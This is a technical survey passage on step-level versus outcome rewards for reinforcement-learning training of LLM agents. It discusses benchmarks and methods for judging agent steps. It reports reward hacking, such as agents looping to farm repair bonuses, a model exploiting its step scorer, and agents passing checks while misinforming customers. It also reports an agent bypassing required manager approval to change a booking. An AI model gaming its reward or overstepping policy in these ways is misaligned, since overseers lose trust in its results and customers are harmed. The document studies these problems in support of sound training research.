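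Many step rewards, such as points for meeting a rubric item or running a valid command, don't have this form because nothing is subtracted later. According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), repeated bonuses are the bigger problem because they favor long attempts. A one-time bonus avoids this, but it can still make a worse route more attractive than a better one. TRCA's rewards for new evidence, described in the previous section, are mostly one-time bonuses.

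Bonuses for recovery are especially risky if the trainer doesn't penalize the error. Suppose the agent removes a filter from its query, which lowers its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2, and then puts the filter back. Scoring each step by its change in potential gives −0.4 for the removal and +0.4 for the repair. A trainer who rewards only the repair gives the agent 0.4 each time it repeats the loop, and three loops add up to more reward than a correct answer. In general, for tasks without a discount, the added rewards around any closed loop must sum to zero (Brown University lecture slides, 2024).

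Klassen illustrates the rule with a bicycle. Each move scores −1, and moves toward the goal get a bonus of 3. A move forward and a move back then total 2 − 1 = +1, so going in circles scores more than reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for approaching a goal and didn't penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

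FactAgent's fact-based rewards come close to the required form, because each is a change in the measured usefulness of the recorded facts. But this measure doesn't return to zero at the end, so an agent that has gathered useful facts keeps the reward even if its answer is wrong.

Designers sometimes give up the guarantee deliberately. A company that wants to discourage careless assumptions even when the agent always catches them has to change which policy is best. It also has to do this if the agent can earn the outcome reward by editing the monthly report, because step rewards that keep the guarantee leave that strategy ranked as it was against the others.

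### Adding step scores to the outcome

The simplest way to use both signals is to add them. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* gives each of FactAgent's steps the shared outcome advantage plus its own step reward multiplied by a weight $\Omega$. With the March figures, the assumption would get 0.50 − 0.40$\Omega$, which is negative only if $\Omega$ is above 1.25. If $\Omega$ is 1, the assumption still gets +0.10, while the repair at step 5 gets +1.20. The right weight depends on how large the two signals are, and a weight that suits one task may not suit another.

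### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) avoids choosing a weight. It uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, and uses a process reward model only when every attempt in the group has failed, because the outcome advantages are then all zero. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, all eight attempts in a group fail about 66% of the time. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in one mathematics dataset and 82.9% in a harder one.

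In those groups, each step $j$ of attempt $i$ gets the sum of its own and all later step scores, normalized over every step in the group:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

where $\bar c$ and $\sigma(c)$ are the mean and standard deviation of these sums.

The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO is a version of GRPO that corrects a bias in the original.

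| Training signal | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Product of step scores, in every group | 10.0% |
| Summed step scores, in every group | 21.7% |
| Outcomes only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Outcomes only, Dr. GRPO | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, only where every attempt failed | 26.7% |
| Summed step scores, only where every attempt failed (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

The gate made much more difference than the method of combining scores. Adding it to the crude product raised the result from 10.0% to 26.7%, and replacing the product with step-level credit then added about one point. With a seven-billion-parameter model, VeriGate averaged 43.6%, compared with 42.0% for GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20% and 12%, but these are averages of relative gains, so a rise from 6.67% to 10% on one small contest counts as a 50% improvement.

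They also tried adding a share of the outcome reward to every step in every group, and found no consistent benefit from increasing the share. This variant reintroduces the length problem, because a correct attempt with twelve steps receives the bonus twice as many times as one with six.

VeriGate's own sums also have this problem. Suppose every attempt has six steps and the scorer gives each step 0.9. The sums run from 5.4 at the first step down to 0.9 at the last, so the first step gets an advantage of +1.46 and the last gets −1.46, although the scorer rated them equally. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising all the sums in a group by the same amount doesn't affect training. But if the scorer rates every step 0.1 higher, the first sum rises by 0.6 and the last by only 0.1, so the proof doesn't apply. Even so, the summed version did better in their tests than one that used each step's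 score alone, which averaged 25.3%.

The gate would not help with step 3 of the March case. Half of the attempts in that group succeed, so VeriGate applies ordinary GRPO and the assumption still gets the full +0.5. The method gives the model a training signal on problems it can't yet solve, but it doesn't change how credit is assigned within successful attempts. The VeriGate paper reports tests only on mathematics and lists tool use and long tasks as open questions.

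### Putting both rewards on one scale

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, use both signals in every attempt. Their agents answer questions by searching, and a language model trained as a judge gives each turn a score $\hat r_t$ between 0 and 1. With $r_o$ equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the reward for a turn before the final answer is

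$$r_t = \hat r_t + r_o - 1$$

The formula, called ReNorm, is derived by subtracting each signal's average, assuming both averages are one half. Rewards range from 0 to 1 for turns in successful attempts and from −1 to 0 for turns in failed ones. If a judge gave the March assumption 0.2 and the later check 0.9, those turns would receive 0.2 and 0.9 in a successful attempt and −0.8 and −0.1 in a failed one, so a good step in a failed attempt is penalized much less than a bad one.

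These step scores are rewards, which still have to be converted into advantages. Xu and colleagues train with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which calculates an advantage by adding up the later rewards and subtracting a critic's prediction. A turn in a failed attempt can therefore have a positive advantage if the critic predicted a lower total.

They compared ReNorm with three alternatives, using a three-billion-parameter model and three sets of questions.

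| Treatment of step rewards | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Used as they are, next to the outcome reward | 38.4% |
| Rescaled so that their total lies between 0 and 1 | 43.6% |
| Added up and included in the outcome reward | 44.6% |
| ReNorm | 49.1% |

On seven sets of questions, the full method reached 37.5%, against 32.7% for the best agent trained on outcomes alone. With seven-billion-parameter models, the lead was smaller, at 40.0% to 38.1%. The choice of judge mattered as much as the formula. When Xu and colleagues replaced the judge with other models, the larger agent averaged between 32.6% and 34.9%, worse than with outcomes alone.

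ReNorm still rewards extra turns in successful attempts, since each turn earns between 0 and 1. This had little opportunity to affect the experiments, because they allowed at most two or three turns and the agent settled on a single search per question. In a 64-turn software repair, the total of the step rewards could far exceed the single point for the answer.

Whether the assumption about the averages holds also depends on the task. In the attempts that Xu and colleagues collected, the mean step score was 0.65, and their trained agents answered roughly 40% of questions correctly, so the two averages sum to about 1, as the formula requires. On a task with a 10% success rate and the same step scores, the average turn would earn −0.25, and longer attempts would earn less reward even if their steps were just as good. Subtracting the measured averages instead of one half would avoid this.

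## How step rewards compare with outcome rewards

Most of the step-reward methods described so far did better than training on outcomes alone, at least in their developers' own tests. But Xu and colleagues' larger search agent did worse with step rewards than without them when they replaced its judge. If a program can check the result of a task, an outcome reward takes almost no resources to compute for each attempt, so a trainer has to consider what step scores would add.

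### Two early experiments

Uesato and colleagues made the first careful comparison in 2022, using GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. Their outcome-based model, which had 70 billion parameters, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and training reinforced the ones with the correct final answer. The process-based version of the same model learned to imitate worked solutions written by people.

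The two models gave wrong final answers about equally often. Human raters then read 200 solutions with correct answers from each model and looked for mistakes in the reasoning.

| Training | Wrong final answers | Flawed reasoning behind correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a scorer trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
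| Imitation, then reinforcement learning with a scorer trained on step labels | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The figures for flawed reasoning are rough. The 19.8% would fall to 7.9% if both raters had to object to a solution and rise to 31.7% if one objection were enough.

The first two rows show the best-known result, but they compare trial and error with imitation as much as outcomes with steps. The last two rows isolate the type of feedback better and show almost no difference. The scorer trained on final answers had apparently learned to judge steps, since its predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time but with its own training labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to correct answers. In *Reinforcement Learning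 with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues argue more generally that outcome rewards encourage correct reasoning indirectly.

In 2023, Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model (GPT-4), harder problems and more human step labels than the earlier study (about 800,000, compared with fewer than 10,000). They trained one scorer on step labels and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of many solutions to a problem. The scorer trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition-style problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it was right on 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

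These two scorers learned from different solutions. The one trained on final answers had about ten times as many, while the step labels concentrated on wrong solutions that looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which several scorers learned from identical solutions and only the labels differed. The large step scorer, rather than people, supplied the step labels. Step labels gave the best results at every size of training set, partly because a check of the final answer accepts solutions that reach the right answer by luck. When the large scorer labeled each whole solution as right or wrong, the results were better than with the answer check but worse than with step labels.

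Lightman and colleagues' experiment shows that step labels produce a better scorer of finished solutions than outcome labels do, but they did not use either scorer to train the model that wrote the solutions. Training is a harder test because the model changes in response to the scores and can learn to exploit them, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

### How much data each kind of reward needs

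Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under certain conditions, there is a limit to how many more attempts outcome training needs than step training. This holds even though step labels seem to contain much more information than a single result for the whole attempt.

They consider a fixed set of $n$ recorded attempts, each with $H$ steps. Every step has a true reward, but the trainer has only the total $R$ for each attempt. The trainer can still look for the step rewards that best explain the totals:

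$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{\text{attempts}} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h) - R\Big)^2$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of candidate reward functions. Suppose the recorded March attempts differ only at step 3, and the agent succeeds 20% of the time after the careless assumption and 80% of the time after counting the cancelled orders. The best fit assigns the difference of 0.6 to step 3, although nobody scored that step. The trainer can then give the inferred rewards to any algorithm that expects step rewards.

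The theorem limits the error that this introduces. With probability at least $1-\delta$, for any policy $\pi$,

$$\big|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the true expected total under policy $\pi$, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the total that the inferred rewards predict, and $\lesssim$ ignores a constant factor. The number $C$ measures how well the data cover what $\pi$ does. It is the largest ratio of how often $\pi$ takes some action in some situation to how often the recorded policy did.

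Surprisingly, a ratio for single actions is enough. A simpler analysis would use the ratio for whole trajectories, which can be much larger. Suppose a new policy makes the right choice with probability 0.9 at each of ten steps, the old policy made it with probability 0.45, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. The ratio is 2 for each step but $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ for a sequence of ten right choices.

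Training with true step rewards usually needs the same coverage of single actions. Jia and colleagues therefore conclude that outcome rewards are no harder to learn from than step rewards, apart from factors that grow as a power of the number of steps. They attribute any gap in practice to the algorithms. GRPO, for example, gives every step the same credit without estimating which one explains the result. They also prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as ideal step rewards, whereas action values can lead to a worse policy.

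The theorem offers only limited reassurance for agents. Its upper bound on the number of attempts needed for a given accuracy grows with $H^3$, so a 64-turn software repair could need about 1,200 times as many attempts as a six-step task, though the real number may be much lower. Coverage is a bigger problem. An agent's situation normally includes its whole history, so two attempts that diverge never share a later situation. The ratio for the last step then equals the ratio for the whole trajectory, so $C$ can be enormous even with true step rewards.

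The proof also assumes that the data has already been collected. If no recorded attempt counted the cancelled orders, the data can't show that counting them helps, and the theorem provides no way to explore new attempts. The theorem covers the number of attempts needed, but not the computation needed to find the best-fitting rewards. It also defines the outcome as the sum of the true step rewards, so it doesn't cover faults that leave the outcome unchanged, such as a careless assumption that the agent always corrects.

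### DeepSeek's objections

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model largely with rules that checked final answers. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), lists process reward models among the approaches that did not work, and gives three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Checking whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard, because models label steps unreliably and people can't label enough of them. The report also says that a trained step scorer inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes resources and complicates training. DeepSeek still found such scorers useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, which fits Lightman and colleagues' results, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation.

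The objection that steps are hard to define mostly doesn't apply to agents, because their turns have clear boundaries. In Ren and colleagues' search agent, most of the variation in predicted success was between turns. The objection still applies to long passages of reasoning within a turn, such as the one containing the assumption at step 3.

The labeling problem is only partly solved. Rollouts need no labels, and language models can now label steps cheaply, but their labels aren't necessarily accurate. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, two language models using the same rubric barely agreed beyond chance on steps of pure reasoning.

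Reward hacking remains a problem for trained scorers. Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule delayed it, but their model eventually learned to exploit the scorer. Methods such as GiGPO and ProVer have no trained scorer to exploit because they calculate credit from actual results, but any flaw in the outcome check also affects that credit.

Of the objections to step rewards, the one about computation has weakened most. ProVer and DM-PRM both improved on GRPO with little extra computation, but their experiments were small, and neither repeated DeepSeek's test at its original scale.

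### Thinkingbox and rewards from the final state

Outcome rewards have improved agents' performance on tasks that seem well suited to step supervision. The business tasks in Thinkingbox require an agent to question a customer, follow company policy and update several records. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports that Microsoft researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on such tasks using GRPO and no step scores. An attempt earned 1 if it passed every check on its result and 0 otherwise. For most tasks, passing required the database to end in exactly the right state.

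Training used 187 tasks that were separate from the benchmark. It ran for 50 updates, each comparing 18 groups of eight attempts, for a total of 7,200 attempts. The trained model then attempted each of 507 benchmark tasks 20 times.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks passed in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks passed at least once | 453 | 446 |

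The gain is several times the standard error of either average (about 1.6 points). Training mostly made the agent more consistent. According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), the researchers suggest that the model concentrated on methods that already worked and lost a few that had rarely worked. The trained model's average was slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.31%, but Astra passed all 20 attempts on more than twice as many tasks.

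*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveler who asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. Before training, the agent changed the booking without approval, refunded money and marked the request as solved in 15 of 20 attempts. After training, it left the booking and payments alone every time. Rewarding the final state can therefore teach an agent to follow a procedural rule, provided that breaking the rule shows up in the records.

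A step score that simply rewarded valid tool calls would have been a poor substitute for an outcome reward, because it would have approved much of the work in failed attempts. Across 12 models, 81% of failed attempts ended normally after the agent had used at least one tool to change something, and 67% also had no explicit error in the last tool response.

The researchers also chose tasks that suit outcome rewards. They tested the untrained model on a larger pool and kept tasks where its estimated success rate was between 8% and 90%. At 8%, all eight attempts in a group fail about half the time, which gives GRPO no training signal. At 50%, all eight fail less than 1% of the time. VeriGate's results on mathematics suggest that step scores help most on hard tasks like those the selection removed.

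The experiment has no version with step rewards, so it can't show whether they would have helped. It is also unclear how different the training tasks were from the test. PyTorchKR points out that the researchers' blog post calls the benchmark a test in unfamiliar domains, while the notes published with the code describe new tasks in the same domains. The researchers have not released the training tasks.

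Checking the database also misses some errors. For 477 of the 507 benchmark tasks, no check covers the agent's final message, so an agent could update the records correctly, tell the customer something false and still pass. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Putting Task Expertise into RL*, point out that a database query can return the expected result without meaning the same thing as the correct query. If no orders had been cancelled in March, the March agent's query without a filter would have earned full reward. To address this problem, they reshaped the reward and had experts verify the training data.

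### What a fair comparison requires

A fair test of step rewards against outcome rewards should start both agents from the same model, train them on the same tasks and give them the same outcome reward. It should also give them the same number of rollouts, counting any continuations used to score steps, though tokens and tool calls are a better measure because rollouts vary in length. If the step method uses 20% more tokens and tool calls, the outcome method should get 20% more rollouts or training time.

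A comparison of step rewards with outcome rewards should count the cost of judging in each method's budget, including labeling examples and training the scorer. Even when budgets are equal, step rewards may do better because a strong judge contributes knowledge that the policy lacks. To check for this, the trainer should also have the same judge score whole attempts. If the gain is just as large, it comes from the judge's knowledge and not from scoring individual steps.

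Unequal tuning can bias comparisons between step rewards and outcome rewards, and it is easy to overlook. Step rewards add choices about weights, wording and how to combine scores. If a developer tries ten versions and reports the best, step rewards have an advantage over an outcome-reward baseline that ran once. Both methods should get the same tuning effort on tasks outside the final test, followed by several training runs from different random seeds.

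Recent agent papers meet parts of this standard.

| Method | What the comparison controlled | What remained unequal or uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| ProVer | Extra attempts for GRPO; random choice of segments | Variation between training runs |
| DM-PRM | Same training algorithm with and without step scores | Only one side had a judge; some results come from single runs |
| Agent-RRM | Outcome rewards with and without the judge's score | The version with critiques also trained on a second attempt at each task |
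| PRO-Step | Same search data with and without the step verdict | Only the step version had a weight to tune |
| FactAgent | Same agent with and without step rewards | Writing down facts seems to have weakened the version without them |

ProVer comes closest to an equal comparison on rollouts, since GRPO also got extra attempts. For DM-PRM, equalizing compute would hardly matter because judging used so little of it, but the judge's knowledge could still explain much of the gain. Tuning the weight of the step reward also matters, since PRO-Step's step verdict raised average accuracy at one weight and lowered it at another.

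Xu and colleagues came close to testing the judge on whole attempts. Their agent did better when it received the judge's scores at individual turns than when the same scores were added up and included in the outcome reward. This suggests that the placement of the scores matters as well as the information they contain, although the two versions also scaled the rewards differently.

### Choosing by task

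For short tasks with a reliable check, outcome rewards are the sensible default. A trainer can run many attempts with little compute, and bad steps usually lead to bad results. Step scores are worth trying when nearly every attempt fails, or when people will rely on the reasoning as well as the answer, as a student does with a worked solution.

The case for step scores is stronger on long tasks, even when the outcome check is perfect, because each step may have only a small effect on the result. Suppose a careless habit lowers the chance of success from 51% to 49%. A trainer would need about 5,000 attempts with the habit and 5,000 without it for that difference to reach twice its standard error. Rollouts from the middle of an attempt remove the noise from earlier steps, but not from later ones. A judge with a clear criterion could recognize the habit in a single attempt. For long tasks, it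 is reasonable to keep the outcome reward and add step scores only where they improve results at the same total cost.

If nobody can check the result, the trainer has to rely on judgment of either the finished work or the steps. Step criteria are most useful for such tasks when people know what sound work looks like, as an accountant does in the March case. But the evidence is weakest for these tasks, because researchers need correct answers to measure progress. Even Xu and colleagues, who designed their method for tasks without verifiable results, tested it on questions with known answers.

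Irreversible actions need their own step criteria, no matter how good the final check is. Suppose the March agent copies customer records into a public spreadsheet, calculates the average and deletes the spreadsheet. The final state looks clean, but someone may already have downloaded the records. During training, a rule on the change log can penalize the copying even though the agent undid it. Once the agent works with real customers, the check has to happen before the action runs.

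## Testing whether a step scorer judges correctly

Before training with a step scorer, a developer needs to know whether people agree on the right labels, whether the scorer reproduces those labels, and whether the labeled steps affect the result. Each question needs its own test. People might all agree that step 3 of the March case is careless while the scorer misses it. Or a scorer might match human labels perfectly, yet correcting the steps it flags might rarely turn a failed attempt into a success.

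### Human labels for agent steps

In *AgentProcessBench* (March 2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues had experts label every step of 1,000 agent trajectories, 8,509 steps in all. The 200 tasks come in equal numbers from four benchmarks, which cover questions that take several searches, general assistant work, tool calls and customer service. Five models attempted each task. A step is one message from the agent, including any tool calls in it, and gets one of three labels:

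- +1 if the step is correct and advances the task
- 0 if it is reasonable but has little or no clear effect, such as opening a valid address that fails to load
- −1 if it is wrong or harmful, such as misreading a tool's output, breaking a policy, or repeating a failed action unchanged

Once the agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something the mistake doesn't affect. In the March case, the labels would probably be as follows.

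| Step | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lists the tables | +1 | Finds the relevant table |
| 2. Inspects the orders table | +1 | Finds the status column |
| 3. Assumes cancelled orders are too few to matter | −1 | Makes a false claim that the next step relies on |
| 4. Averages all March orders | −1 | Depends on the false claim |
| 5. Checks the report and recomputes | +1 | Finds and corrects the error |
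| 6. Reports the corrected average | +1 | Completes the task |

Without the check at step 5, step 6 would also get −1. Step 3 would be harder to label if the assumption had happened to be true. Model judges are instructed to give −1 to invented evidence and 0 to claims that are debatable on the available evidence, and a lucky guess could count as either.

Two experts labeled each trajectory independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps, then settled the rest by discussion. Because most steps are correct, part of that agreement is chance. Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement beyond chance used earlier, removes that part:

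$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of steps with agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.767 implies a $p_e$ of about 53%.

The experts also had official solutions and labels suggested by three language models, because pilot studies had shown that the harder tasks were ambiguous. Two people who read the same suggestions may agree just because they both followed them, so Fan and colleagues had a separate group relabel 100 random trajectories without the suggestions. The new labels matched the original ones on 84.06% of the steps, and Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions made the work easier without biasing it much. The final labels agreed with the models' suggestions only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, so the experts didn't simply copy them. But two experts had already settled the original labels between them,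 so two people working separately without suggestions might agree on fewer than 84.06% of the steps.

### How closely models match the labels

Fan and colleagues then tested 20 language models as judges. Step accuracy is the share of steps that a judge labels as the experts did. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the judge's first −1 is on the same step as the experts', or in which neither marks a −1. A judge that labeled the March assumption 0 but got the other five steps right would have a step accuracy of 5/6, or 83%, yet it would miss the first error.

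| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

Newer models would probably do better than these. Based on the benchmark's published label shares, a judge that called every step correct would have a step accuracy of about 63%. Several of the smaller models scored below that baseline.

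The most common error of the two judges that Fan and colleagues examined most closely was giving +1 to steps that didn't deserve it. The weaker judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did this more. Both had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they frequently labeled +1. A search that finds nothing may or may not prove useful later, and the step itself doesn't show which. Only about 5% of the steps are neutral, so a judge can mislabel nearly all of them and still have high step accuracy. The mistake could be more serious in training, because an agent rewarded for the sum of its step scores would get extra reward for pointless lookups.

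On the longest quarter of trajectories, step accuracy also fell by 4 to 13 points, and first-error accuracy fell by 11 to 22 points.

The share of correct steps is also a poor measure of the agents. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had the lowest success rate of the five but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks. Suppose it takes two correct steps, makes an error and stops, so 67% of its steps are correct. A stronger agent takes six correct steps, makes an error, and continues for nine more steps that depend on that error. Only 38% of its steps are correct, although it got further. Using the average step label as the reward would therefore encourage agents to quit early.

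### Choosing among eight attempts

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the judges' labels help pick a successful attempt. On tasks from GAIA, the general assistant benchmark, each judge chose one of eight attempts by predicting the outcome, by the share of steps it labeled +1, or by first narrowing the attempts by predicted outcome and then using the step labels.

| Judge | Predicted outcome | Share of +1 steps | Both |
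|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruct | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

Adding step labels to the predicted outcome helped every judge. But a majority vote among the eight answers, which needs no judge, reached 49.1%, and only three of the five judges beat it. Choosing perfectly among the eight answers would have reached 77.4%. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 tasks, so each task counts for almost two points. Gemini's gain from the step labels is a single task.

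Gemini matched the experts' labels more closely than DeepSeek-V3.2 did, but DeepSeek with thinking picked better attempts. This suggests that a scorer that agrees more with the labels doesn't always choose better, though a difference of three tasks is weak evidence.

The carry-forward rule also affected the judges' choices. When the judges assessed every step independently, DeepSeek with thinking fell from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini from 58.5% to 52.8%, but DeepSeek without thinking rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Fan and colleagues suggest that the rule helps judges that can identify which later steps depend on an error.

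### Earlier tests in mathematics and on the web

Step labels for agents developed from tests in mathematics. After Lightman and colleagues published their 800,000 step labels, ProcessBench collected about 3,400 solutions to competition-level problems, and experts marked the first error in each. PRMBench tests which types of error a scorer can detect, using about 6,200 cases with 83,000 steps. Both use fixed solution texts, without unexpected tool results or customers who change an order halfway through.

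ProcessBench has become much easier for judges. The small judge described earlier, which was trained only on outcomes, reached 85.2 on it, but the same training raised its AgentProcessBench score only slightly. Progress in checking mathematics therefore carried over only weakly to checking agents. The mathematical tests are still useful as an inexpensive first check, since a scorer that can't find an arithmetic error probably can't check an agent's calculations either. PRMBench can also show which kinds of error a scorer tends to miss.

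AgentRewardBench, from 2025, moved the testing of judges to web agents. Experts reviewed about 1,300 attempts using a rubric that included success and side effects. Its labels apply to whole attempts, so it can show whether a judge notices that an agent changed the customer's address while buying the right item, but not whether the judge would identify the step that changed it. A similarly named test, Agent-RewardBench, has judges choose between two responses.

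### Finding the decisive error

In another group of tests, a judge reads a failed attempt and has to identify the step that caused the failure. The best-known, Who&When, contains failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), who built it, define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Their best method for finding that step was right 14.2% of the time.

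Models have improved since then. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 126 of the Who&When failures. GPT-5.5 named the labeled step in 45.2% of them, compared with 11.9% for a random choice. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, scored between 45.2% and 50.0% in repeated runs.

Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered 14 of the labels uncertain. GPT-5 found the labeled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. In nine of the uncertain cases, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step.

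A failed attempt may also have several steps where a different action could have prevented the failure. If the March agent had reported the wrong average, counting the cancelled orders at step 3, filtering them out at step 4 or checking the report at step 5 would each have prevented the failure. The Who&When definition selects step 3 because it is the earliest. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) instead labels every step that contributed to a failure, including each unchanged repetition of an unsuccessful query. Labeling every contributing step suits training better because a trainer has to score every step.

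Judges often blame a step that comes too late. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, describe an agent that clicked the wrong link at step 12 and spent the following steps trying to recover. The failed recovery looks worse than the click that made it necessary. Their method, SOAP, gives each step an error score $S$ based on a language model's internal representation of it, then passes some of the blame back:

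$$\tilde S(s_i) = S(s_i) + \gamma B_i$$

$B_i$ is the average error score of the later steps, weighted by the model's attention to step $i$ as it processes each one, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the correction. With a nine-billion-parameter model, SOAP found the labeled step in 47.6% of failures in one part of Who&When and 34.5% in another, compared with 39.7% and 21.8% for the best prompting method on the same model. The test portions contained only about 63 and 29 failures.

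A shortcut in the test's design can also produce a high score. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) finds that rules using only a step's position reach up to 96.4% accuracy under a conventional way of labeling failures. It also checks, at each point in 596 failed attempts, whether the correct remaining actions could still produce the required final state. In 66 attempts, a particular step made success impossible, and on those the position rules scored 44.2%, close to the 42.5% for random guessing. The other 530 have no such step, so by this definition they have no decisive error for a judge to find.

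Planting errors avoids the need to guess which step was decisive. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures that its builders made by replaying the start of a successful attempt exactly and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the builders kept an error only if it turned the success into a failure, so the label has a causal basis. But planted errors may differ from natural ones in ways that reveal they were planted. When Zhao and colleagues planted faults in real attempts, a simple check for traces of editing detected one set perfectly. They therefore did not count results on their own planted faults as evidence about judges.

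### Whether the labeled steps changed the result

A judge who reads a finished log can't distinguish a step that caused a failure from one that merely preceded it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that claims about causes need an experiment in which someone restores the agent to a point in the attempt, changes one thing, and lets it continue.

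Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested judges' labels this way on software repairs. They restarted an agent from points throughout 47 failed attempts, running an average of 331 continuations per attempt, to estimate its chance of success at each point. Four language models, acting as judges, had produced 162 labels marking the first mistake in these attempts. For 107 labels (66%), the estimated chance of success did not fall at the labeled step. Only seven labels marked the step where it fell the most. Two of the judges, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, also reported mistakes in eight of ten successful attempts.

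The judges didn't agree with one another either. GPT-5.5 and OpenAI's o3 chose the same step in 21 of 57 attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra did so in 52, but their agreement adds little evidence because the models are closely related. A human annotator did only slightly better than the judges on the main measure, with no drop at five of the ten labels that Shen and colleagues tested.

The labels may still have been right about the quality of the steps, since a careless step does no harm if the agent always catches it. Some of the labeled steps also probably did a little harm that the experiment missed, because with 16 continuations before a step and 16 after it, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 0.18. The result matters most for deciding where to intervene. In a calculation based on the recorded attempts, restarting at the point where the measured prospects had become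 poor raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a step labeled by a judge lowered it by 0.03 to 0.08.

Restarting an agent can change the result by itself, because a second try may succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this. A judge reads a failed attempt, chooses a step $t$ and proposes a replacement action $a'$. The same agent then continues $k = 5$ times from the replacement and five times from its original action $a_t$. The score is the difference in success rates:

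$$\text{repair score} = \frac{m' - m}{k}$$

where $m'$ is the number of successes after the replacement and $m$ the number after the original action. Suppose a failed March attempt is restored to step 3. If the agent succeeds four times out of five after counting the cancelled orders, and once out of five after repeating its assumption, the repair scores 60 points.

On 62 failures in a simulated back office, the highest-scoring of 13 models gained 51.3 points, though none of the differences between models was statistically reliable. There were five failures that no model could repair. Canale and Soulis point out that a repair can work even if it isn't made at the original cause. In the March case, replacing the faulty query at step 4 would work as well as replacing the assumption at step 3.

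Some models also watched attempts in progress and could replace at most one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterward but the weakest of the five live supervisors. A judge's performance when it sees the whole attempt is therefore weak evidence of how well it would score steps as they happen.

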